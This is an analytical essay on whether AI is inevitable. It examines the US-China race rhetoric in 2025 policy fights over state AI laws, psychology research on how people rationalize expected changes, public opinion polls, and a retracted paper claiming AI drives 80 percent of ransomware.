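The wheel example is stronger evidence against the claim about spread than the claim about invention, since people had invented the wheel but used it only on toys. Barnett and colleagues could answer that carts offered little without strong draft animals. They may be right, but then they are judging a technology's usefulness by whether people used it. Drago's main complaint is that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because adoption is always taken to show that a technology offered a decisive advantage, and lack of adoption to show that it didn't.

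Testing the theory would require estimating a technology's advantage first and then seeing what people did. Nuclear weapons come closest to such a test, and most states that could have built them did not. A defender could reasonably argue that Japan and Germany had a substitute in American protection. By the same reasoning, though, an ally's AI should also count as a substitute, and a country could then decline to build its own without being ruined.

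The essay's forecast about AI would be seriously weakened if the leading countries knew how to build fully autonomous workers but kept to an agreement not to for a long period, even under pressure, or if firms that pair people with AI kept beating firms that have only AI. Barnett and colleagues propose no such test and give no date, so nothing that happens by 2035 or 2050 could prove them wrong.

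Drago also disputes the GPT-4 example. Google's researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, though the company could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion from donors who did not expect a return. Decisions like these help explain why GPT-4 was built so soon after it became possible, though other people would probably have built a similar model a few years later. Drago's other example is renewable energy, which governments subsidized for decades before it could compete. He says it supplies close to half of the world's electricity, but it supplies about a third, and close to half is roughly its share of generating capacity. The example still shows that governments can change which of two technologies matures first.

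Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, criticizes the essay on different grounds, for assuming that humanity will stay as bad at acting together as it is today. He accepts that humanity is poorly coordinated now but thinks this could change, and that a civilization able to act deliberately could choose its route, though he gives no date either.

### Paris, San Francisco and Washington

On February 11, 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told foreign leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said that the world faced a new industrial revolution but that "it will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks. Taken literally, this is the opposite of claiming that regulation is futile, because it assumes that regulators could prevent the revolution.

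Vance also said the administration refused to see AI as something that would "inevitably automate away our labor force", a claim Barnett and colleagues would make in October. He promised that AI would never replace human beings. He based this on the fact that most immediate uses of AI assisted workers, which is little evidence about later uses. He argued separately against safety rules, saying that large companies often ask for them to keep smaller competitors out, an argument that doesn't depend on there being a rival country.

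OpenAI made the race argument in much more detail when the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. The White House had received 8,755 comments by the March deadline, and some called for federal preemption of state AI laws, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI (2025) also called for preemption. Its submission, signed by Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said the American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing.

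OpenAI wrote in its submission that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year and that it saw no reason for progress to stop soon. In one example, it said the price of a token (a piece of a word) fell 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On OpenAI's own price list, the charge for input text fell only from $30 to $5 per million tokens, though that was still a sixfold fall in little more than a year.

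OpenAI justified most of its requests by citing the rivalry with China instead. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and argued that state laws gave China an advantage because officials can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It asked for relief from state rules on frontier model security, naming SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. On copyright, it wrote that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies lost fair use protection, "the race for AI is effectively over."

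In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), Lehane gave a plainer reason for preemption, describing it as an incentive for companies to let the federal government test their models voluntarily. In return, they would not have to "go through the state stuff", which he thought would be worse than anything the federal government could do. A company could want this bargain even if China had no AI industry.

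The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". In it, President Trump wrote that global competitors were racing to exploit AI and called it a national security imperative for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the section on red tape, the administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (quoted in MeriTalk). It proposed to withhold federal AI money from states with "burdensome" rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones.

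| Statement | Type of claim | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| AI that replaces human labor will inevitably arrive (Barnett and colleagues) | Invention and spread | Simultaneous inventions, similar ancient societies, the economics of automation |
| The AI revolution won't happen if governments overregulate (Vance) | The reverse of a futility claim | High investment in lightly regulated America |
| AI costs fall tenfold a year, with no end in sight (OpenAI) | Pace | Past prices and benchmark results |
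| Without fair use, America loses the race (OpenAI) | Race argument | An expectation that China will ignore copyright |
| America must dominate because competitors are racing (White House) | Race argument | None in Trump's statement |

### AI will come, but perhaps not here

Industry witnesses in the Senate called AI unstoppable and also warned that regulation would stop it. These claims are consistent if they mean that AI will be built somewhere, and that if one country regulates it, another will build it instead. Vance was speaking mainly to Europeans and probably wanted them to understand him this way.

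Whether a rule would lose the race depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much the rule slows it down. Suppose the leading country is L months ahead, a rule reduces its speed by a share s, and its rival carries on at the leader's old speed. The rival then catches up after

L / s months

With a lead of six months, a rule that slows companies by 2 percent would take 25 years to use up the lead. A 5 percent slowdown would take ten years, and a 25 percent slowdown would take two. This calculation is only a rough guide, because a rival may be improving faster than the leader, and a small delay could grow if AI speeds up AI research. But any claim that a law will make the US lose the race depends on the size of the slowdown, and OpenAI's submission contains no estimate of it.

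For laws like SB 53, which California passed that September, s was probably very small. SB 53 mainly required developers to write and publish a safety plan, and OpenAI had already been publishing one voluntarily since 2023. The race argument was stronger against a ban on training with copyrighted text, which would be far more serious, but that threat mostly did not materialize in 2025. In June a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and it continued to release models.

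The number of bills was weak evidence as well. Most of the 781 would never pass, and many dealt with matters such as faked images of candidates, which do not affect how fast a laboratory can train a model.

### What was China trying to do?

The race argument also depends on whether China is racing. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race language, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI."

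Their evidence was mostly official policy. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and most of their influential advisers doubted that it was close. The government's AI+ Initiative aimed to put existing AI into factories, hospitals and offices, to move the economy away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They also listed Chinese steps on safety, including a counterpart to the West's AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, and an international governance plan that Premier Li Qiang announced that July.

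Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, said that China had made no concerted move to pool its computing power, as a state-led attempt at AGI would require. China's economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese phrase for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may not mean anything like superintelligence.

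Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. China's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which is presumably where OpenAI got its date. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, told officials to take the development of general AI seriously, though it used the same ambiguous phrase. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though Transformer considers that wording cautious and uncommitted.

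Spending figures support Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its 2025 financial year, one and a half times what Alibaba had promised to spend over three years. But low spending doesn't show what China's leaders want. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with so few chips. China may have chosen to spread AI through its economy partly because it lacked the chips to compete on computing power. Supporters of the chip controls could fairly take that as proof that the controls worked.

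On balance, the evidence suggests that China's government was not running a crash program to build AGI in 2025, but that several Chinese companies were trying to build it with fewer resources. This supports a modest version of the race argument, because DeepSeek had come close to the best American models without such a program, and an American company that stopped for two years would have fallen behind Chinese competitors. It does not support the stronger claim that a hostile state was about to seize a decisive weapon, which is the version that would justify setting aside other concerns.

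Companies had been promoting that stronger version for some time. Transformer recounts a report in *The New Yorker* that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times. Some people who make the argument surely believe it, as Transformer acknowledges. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, gave money to research groups that influenced the Biden administration's chip controls.

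### Belief as a cause

Talk of a race can create one. Transformer reports that the Action Plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant remarked that its first line, "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's comment, but it describes the same mechanism as the game of the five laboratories, in which an announcement lowers each side's trust in the other.

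Fisher and Severini trace the general version of this argument to Vernor Vinge, who by 1993 had added the human desire for competitive advantage to his reasons for expecting superhuman machines. Vinge thought the stakes were so high that people would stop at nothing to be first. But Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because "enough powerful competitors" believed it was.

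Fisher and Severini also think confidence that AGI is coming is hard to justify, because it requires assuming that machines can be intelligent, that people can recognize when they are, that history is a reliable guide over long periods, and that technical progress will keep accelerating. They hope that admitting this uncertainty will leave governments more room to act. But they show that sceptics can also be misled by fitting curves. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but the American figure is now above 90.

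Belief in AGI attracts money, but it cannot fully explain why the money continues. Investors also believed in supersonic airliners, which failed because of physics and fuel costs. Investment in AI continues because the models keep improving and customers pay for them. A government can believe in AGI and still regulate AI. If anything, a minister who is certain that machines will outthink people has more reason to want a say in how companies build them.

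The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vast and vague that it takes priority over everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, who dismissed data centers' harm to the climate on the grounds that people will not cooperate to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. AI Now says the promise of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems already affect their citizens. It adds that recent American administrations have actively helped AI companies through investment and executive power.

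AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a precedent. Fear of Japan helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend $1 billion on AI, and the program missed its goals. AI Now assumed that AI would disappoint again, citing a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI systems have since improved much faster than the survey's pessimists expected, which weakens that part of its case. Its complaint about priorities does not depend on that assumption, because even if AGI is close, legislators still have to decide how much pollution to accept or child safety to give up to get there a few months sooner.

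### Ninety-nine to one

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Under Senate rules, it could pass by a simple majority only if its contents concerned the budget, so Senate Republicans, led by Ted Cruz on this issue, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. The IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes a version that would have required states to refrain from regulating AI if they wanted broadband funds.

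Supporters of preempting state AI laws made two main arguments. The first was that rules would slow American companies in the race with China but not their Chinese rivals. The second was that complying with fifty different sets of laws would be costly, even without competition from China. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) had described the coming dispute as one about national security, economic dominance and federalism (the division of power between Washington and the states).

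Federalism turned out to matter most. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. Child safety groups feared that it would wipe out laws protecting children online. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also wanted to protect her state's law against copying singers' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it a day later. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

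Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban had rejected the race argument. Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed, and others probably saw no reason to be on the losing side. But many Republicans who spoke of beating China were unwilling to give up state authority and child safety laws to do it. This is the best evidence from 2025 that other concerns could outweigh the race argument, and it counts against AI Now's view that appeals to AGI end all other arguments.

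Executives also disagreed. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* that June, arguing that AI was changing too quickly to freeze the rules for ten years, and he proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Others cited the same rapid pace as a reason not to regulate.

### After the vote

IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025) noted that the administration's July Action Plan revived the idea of withholding money from states over their AI regulations, three weeks after the Senate had dropped it. In the fall, Republican leaders failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

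An executive order can't cancel a state law, and OpenAI had admitted in a footnote in March that preemption would take an act of Congress. Trump instead told the attorney general to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to leave state child safety laws alone, evidently because of the July vote.

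Trump gave the race as his first reason for the order, writing that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He also complained about fifty conflicting sets of rules and about "ideological bias", and singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. Any of these complaints could have led him to issue the order even without the race.

On December 8, three days before the order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the tighter export rules of October 2023. The two decisions are consistent if, as Trump's AI adviser David Sacks believed, America wins when the world, including China, runs on American technology. But if the danger is that China will build powerful AI first, selling it scarce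 chips is likely to help it much more than a California transparency law would. The race was therefore probably not the administration's main reason for opposing state laws.

Money also influenced the debate, though it is hard to say how much. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, according to Transformer, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority." This wording doesn't show whether concern about China motivated the fund's backers, because a company that simply dislikes regulation would use it too.

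In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2 as planned. In November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. In 2026 legislators agreed to a postponement.

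The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It also wanted to cut costs, since many European politicians feared that the continent was falling behind, and the Trump administration was pressing it to relax its technology laws. The race argument added to the pressure for delay. Legislators in Colorado, who had postponed their own law from February to June 2026, were likewise responding to complaints about cost and workability.

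In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in September 2025. DeepSeek had released its model in between, which made China a closer competitor. If the race had been decisive, he should have been more reluctant the second time. But Wiener had dropped the first bill's outside audits, shutdown requirement and threat of lawsuits over catastrophes, and had limited fines to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. The comparison isn't perfect, since Newsom had also commissioned an expert report in the meantime and Congress had failed to act, but it suggests that the costs and design of the first bill worried him more than China did.

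Other states went ahead with AI laws too. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed one in June, nine days before the Senate vote. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on frontier AI safety about a week after Trump's order. By the end of the year, 38 states had adopted a total of about 100 AI measures.

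## Whether people accept what they are told is inevitable

Many critics of inevitability claims worry more about the public than about legislators. They fear that people who often hear that AI is coming anyway will stop objecting, which would leave politicians with little reason to act. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* asks journalists, academics and teachers not to repeat companies' claims that AI is inevitable, and to focus on the choices that companies and governments make.

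Long before the argument about AI, psychologists studied how people respond to unwelcome changes that look likely. Their experiments give the critics some support, but also suggest that calling a change inevitable can backfire.

### Sweet lemons

For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), the Stanford psychologists Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and the university in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. The survey opened with an invented forecast from experts who had supposedly called the last four elections to within one percentage point. Some respondents read that Al Gore would win by 51 percent to 43, some that George W. Bush would win by the same margin, and others something in between. They then rated how desirable they found each man's presidency on a scale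 from 1 to 9.

Republicans rated a Bush presidency higher the more likely it looked. They also rated a Gore presidency higher when Gore seemed likely to win, though they still much preferred Bush. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell and Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, although this last change fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party didn't adjust their ratings. Kay and colleagues call criticizing something one probably can't have "sour grapes", and praising something unwelcome that is probably coming "sweet lemons".

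A forecast of who will win an election also reveals what other voters think, and that alone could sway people. Kay and colleagues therefore based their second study on a decision that the public doesn't make. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition over the next three years. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. The more likely a very large change was, the less students minded an increase and the more they liked a decrease. When the change was small, its likelihood made no difference. Students always rated a decrease far above an increase, so a very large increase remained unpopular even when it was likely.

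In both studies, only people with something at stake adjusted. If the same is true of AI, the people a forecast threatens, such as workers who expect to lose their jobs, are the most likely to come to terms with it.

### A door left ajar

Other experiments had found that people instead want a thing more when somebody tries to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggested that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

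In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more, and students who thought it was only probable liked them less. Nearly all the difference came from students who drove often.

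The second experiment, with 258 American adults, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that the ban was certain said that phoning while driving mattered less to them, while those who read that it was likely said that phoning mattered more, even when the chance of officials voting the ban down was "quite small". Half of the participants instead read the same text about India, which had neither effect. This makes it unlikely that people were simply guessing from the wording whether the ban was a good idea.

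A small doubt about whether a law would pass was therefore enough to turn acceptance into resistance. Applied to AI, the finding suggests that "nothing can stop this" may calm people, while "this is almost certainly coming, unless regulators get in the way" may provoke them, because it implies that somebody can still stop it. Industry witnesses, OpenAI and Vice President Vance all made versions of the second statement when they warned that rules could stall American AI. Their argument against regulation may have weakened the impression of certainty that helps sell the product. Laurin and colleagues also note that what people perceive probably matters more than the facts, so a listener who distrusts the speaker may never believe that the outcome is certain.

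The two sets of results don't fit together perfectly. Both changes were described as likely but not certain, yet students softened toward a tuition increase with an 80 percent chance of happening, while drivers resisted a "very likely" phone ban. One possible explanation is that the increase would cost students money but the ban would take away a freedom, though neither team tested whether this distinction matters. AI can do either, since a family near a data center may face a higher electricity bill and an office worker may have to use a chatbot their employer bought.

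Both experiments relied on forecasts, but Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, followed real events. She compared attitudes just before and just after San Francisco banned plastic water bottles, Ontario introduced a targeted smoking ban, and Donald Trump became president. In all three cases people viewed the change more favorably in the days after it took effect than in the days before, though they had already known it was coming. This suggests that a company that builds AI into everyone's phone may win more acceptance than one that announces that AI is on its way. Opposition can still be fierce when attitudes soften on average, as when millions of Americans marched against Trump the day after his inauguration.

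The laboratory evidence is thin. The speed-limit experiment had about 25 students in each group. With groups that small, researchers would detect a difference of half a standard deviation, a medium effect by psychologists' convention, only about four times in ten. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. Several of the main results are close to the usual threshold for significance, and some fall short of it. Neither the 2002 nor the 2012 experiments appear to have had a large direct replication. The 2018 field studies support the general idea, and Laurin registered her plan for one of them in advance.

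Cognitive dissonance, one of the theories Kay and colleagues drew on, has also had a setback. In a classic dissonance experiment, people who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion then move toward the opinion in the essay. The largest attempt to repeat it, across many laboratories, failed, and *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) describes how researchers are still arguing about what follows. The failure doesn't refute the studies on elections and tuition, which were different experiments. Together, the studies give a reasonable idea of which way people's views shift but a poor idea of how much.

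### Experiments on AI

No published experiment appears to have compared support for regulation between a group told that AI's spread is certain and a group told that people can still prevent it, though a few come close.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four preregistered studies with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They read that an AI system had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it expected them to take that box alone. Their choice could no longer change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

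Even so, about 43 percent of those who read about an AI prediction left the dollar behind, although no AI had predicted anything. When a random process had filled the box, 26 percent did so in the first study and 15 percent in the second. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance about AI doesn't explain the result. In a third study, which used imaginary situations such as a job interview, 37 percent made the equivalent choice after a human expert's prediction, 27 percent after an AI's, and 11 percent with no prediction.

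In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the results of each. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. More and more of them took both boxes, which made the predictions more accurate although the program never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But it has a simpler cause than belief, because anyone who left the dollar and took only Box B earned nothing that round. When the AI always predicted that participants would take only Box B, their behavior barely changed.

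These results show that a baseless prediction can change what a large minority of people do. But each person made the choice alone, with a few dollars at stake, which is very different from a country deciding whether to regulate a technology.

In the focus groups and interviews for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), participants who read that AI finds patterns in data and has no awareness stopped talking about it as an outside force taking over society and began to describe it as something people control. The institute also ran survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, in which 7,867 American adults read a short message and then answered questions, including whether society could reduce bias in AI and which policies they supported. The messages mostly concerned bias, data and responsibility, so the experiments can't show what happens when people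 come to think that AI is avoidable. The explanation of AI as a pattern finder without awareness also depends on treating an AI takeover as a misconception, which many AI researchers would dispute.

Short messages can change support for regulation, at least within the same survey. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. Good news lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidizing it.

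Laurin's design would suit the missing experiment. One group would read that AI agents will certainly take over most office work, a second would read that they very probably will unless Congress acts, and a third would read nothing. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,200 in total, which is fewer than Brodeur and colleagues recruited.

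### What the polls measure

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure beliefs close to a belief in inevitability. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 49 percent of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years. The institute organized the 2023 pause letter, so it takes a side in the debate. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* found that 70 percent expected AI to change their lives significantly within five years.

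A Fox News poll from January 2026 comes closest to showing a belief that action is futile. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of voters who doubt the federal government can regulate AI properly has grown since 2023. But 59 percent of voters in the same poll thought AI was moving too fast. Someone can think Congress is too slow to regulate AI and still want Congress to act faster.

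In a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 British adults for *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), 70 percent felt it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. Kate Devlin, who leads the Digital Futures Institute at King's College London, reports the figure in *Down with AI doom* (2026). In a separate survey in April 2026 for *AI and the Future of Work* (Policy Institute at King's, 2026), two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development.

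Nobody has published a breakdown of one answer by the other, but the totals show how small the overlap could be. If 70 percent hold one view and 67 percent hold the other, at least 37 percent must hold both, because the two figures add up to 137 percent. So more than half of the people who feel unable to avoid AI want it closely regulated, assuming that two surveys a few months apart describe the same public. The totals don't show whether support for regulation would be even higher if people felt less trapped.

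People can also feel that AI is unavoidable in their own lives without believing that governments can do nothing about it. Pedestrians in a city can't avoid car exhaust, for example, and may want strict emission limits for that reason.

### Pushback

People's behavior doesn't look much like resignation. In the Deltapoll survey, 42 percent said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). The youngest adults were more likely than others both to use AI regularly and to limit their use, though they were very confident in their ability to use it. Devlin thinks a feeling of powerlessness is adding to resentment of the big technology companies.

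Opposition is most effective against data centers, because they need land, power and local permits. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 U.S. citizens, 49 percent opposed building new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported it. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data center after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer still pursued the project, but outside the city limits and with a design meant to use much less water.

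AI became an election issue in the congressional midterms of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer, however, judged that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though it noted that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring safety did well. Voters often care about an issue without voting on it, so Transformer's finding is weak evidence that the public is resigned to AI. It is also a reason not to read the Democrats' victory as a public verdict on AI.

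Opinion did not move toward acceptance either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in August 2026 that 46 percent of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024, despite nearly two years of confident claims from executives and officials. Democrats had become less confident and Republicans more confident, perhaps because a Republican administration was promoting the technology, but most people in both parties still wanted strict regulation.

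Critics are therefore probably wrong that inevitability talk makes the public passive. It could still affect what people ask for.

### Resisting what one expects

People who believe that AI can't be stopped have good reason to fight over its terms. *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), a debate article in the journal Global Political Economy, starts from this position, calling AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation". It sets out ways to oppose AI despite an "overwhelming sense" that there is no alternative.

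Hollywood's screenwriters bargained in a similar way. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, they won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI but lets writers use it if the studio agrees. They did not try to keep AI out of film-making altogether. Devlin and colleagues similarly want people to have meaningful ways to consent to AI, including the ability to opt out, and opting out makes sense only if the technology is already everywhere.

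Some such efforts are compatible with the idea that technology advances independently of people, though *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) treats them all as defiance of it. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot but expects everyone else to use one has accepted the claim about spread. Residents who keep a data center out of their town may assume that another town will take it. Only people who try to stop a kind of AI from being built, or to slow it for everyone, dispute the claims about invention and pace.

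This suggests a better version of the critics' worry, that claims of inevitability may narrow people's demands without silencing them. Leach makes a similar argument about senators who considered licensing AI but not slowing it. The surveys can't yet confirm this effect, because they don't compare the demands of people who believe a technology is inevitable with those of people who doubt it. Asking for better terms is also often the sensible choice, whatever people believe about the future.

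### Forecasts as instructions

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the public should give such predictions much less attention. In September 2026, after alarming statements by technology executives had filled the news, she argued in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) that an executive who calls his product the most important in history is selling it and seeking power. People who believe him, she argued, buy the product and make his prediction come true. She writes that "most predictions contain veiled orders" and compares believing them uncritically to obeying a ruler in advance.

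Véliz extends this to frightening predictions. An executive may scare people with a danger he is creating, then get more power by promising to control it. She advises readers to ask who is making a forecast, what evidence supports it and who gains if others believe it. She also wants them not to accept the questions executives choose, and to ask what AI is for before asking who will win the race to build it. She wants a different kind of AI, which uses less energy and doesn't spy on people, but she does not want to stop AI or slow it down.

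Véliz's questions are useful, and would have helped anyone who read McAfee's claim in 2011 that every large company had been hacked. But a speaker with something to gain can still be right. Software companies had money at stake when they predicted in the 1990s that encryption would spread, and it did. She is also too quick to dismiss forecasts about AI as uninformative. People can check how capable the models have become, and several of the sceptics' forecasts have proved less accurate than the executives'.

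She is more convincing when she says that predictions fulfill themselves only if people believe them, but it matters which people do. The depositors in Merton's example could ruin the bank because they could withdraw their money. For AI, a few hundred investors, executives and officials who believe the prediction may be enough to fund the next generation of models, even if most of the public doubts it. Public doubt matters more once companies need customers, permits or votes.

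Véliz's own example is smart glasses, which have failed before and she hopes will fail again. Google stopped selling its first version to consumers in 2015, after bars banned it and strangers objected to its camera. By 2025 Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica were selling millions of pairs of their own model. Public hostility helped delay the product by most of a decade and pushed its makers toward a design that bystanders are less likely to notice.

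## AI attacks, AI defences and post-quantum encryption, 2024 to 2026

Carissa Véliz's advice to ask who gains from a prediction applies well to computer security, where companies sell protection against the attacks they forecast. Since about 2024 they have argued that criminals will inevitably attack with AI, that people are too slow to respond, and that only AI can defend a company. The first part is a spread claim, and it was largely coming true by late 2026, although the best-known evidence for it in 2025 was worthless.

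### Eighty percent of ransomware

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper dated April 10, 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues reported that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors were researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI software for measuring cyber risk.

The paper counts every attack made in 2024 by gangs it classes as "AI-enabled", but it does not show that AI played a part in any particular attack. Eight gangs, led by LockBit with 815 attacks and RansomHub with 548, accounted for 2,272 attacks, or 80.83 percent of the paper's total of 2,811.

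The text presents 2,811 as the number of recorded incidents in 2023 and 2024, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by the ten gangs in a later table, "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors". Play and Medusa, the two gangs in that table that are not among the eight, made 539 of those attacks. So the famous figure seems to be the eight gangs' share of the attacks by these ten, leaving out every other gang. Since the table's heading calls all ten AI-associated, the same calculation could have counted all ten and given 100 percent.

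The evidence for the labels was also poor. For LockBit, RansomHub and two others, the paper cites advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency. None of those advisories mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title includes the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", and counts this forecast as evidence about 2024. The best-supported case was FunkSec, which the security company Check Point had studied, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks.

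Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He pointed out that it described Emotet, a criminal network defunct for years, as AI-powered. It even lists Russia's 2017 NotPetya program as an AI-powered attack. Gooding also complained that the paper provided neither its data nor a definition of "AI-enabled". She contrasted its figure with reports by the European Union's cybersecurity agency and by Verizon, which found criminals using AI to write phishing messages but no sign that it was running ransomware attacks on a large scale. Beaumont thought the real causes of the attacks were stolen passwords and missing two-factor authentication.

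MIT took the paper offline by October 31, 2025. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with a paper that had already given a measurement to two decimal places. MIT Sloan kept its own article on the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, with an editor's note saying that the article no longer refers to the working paper.

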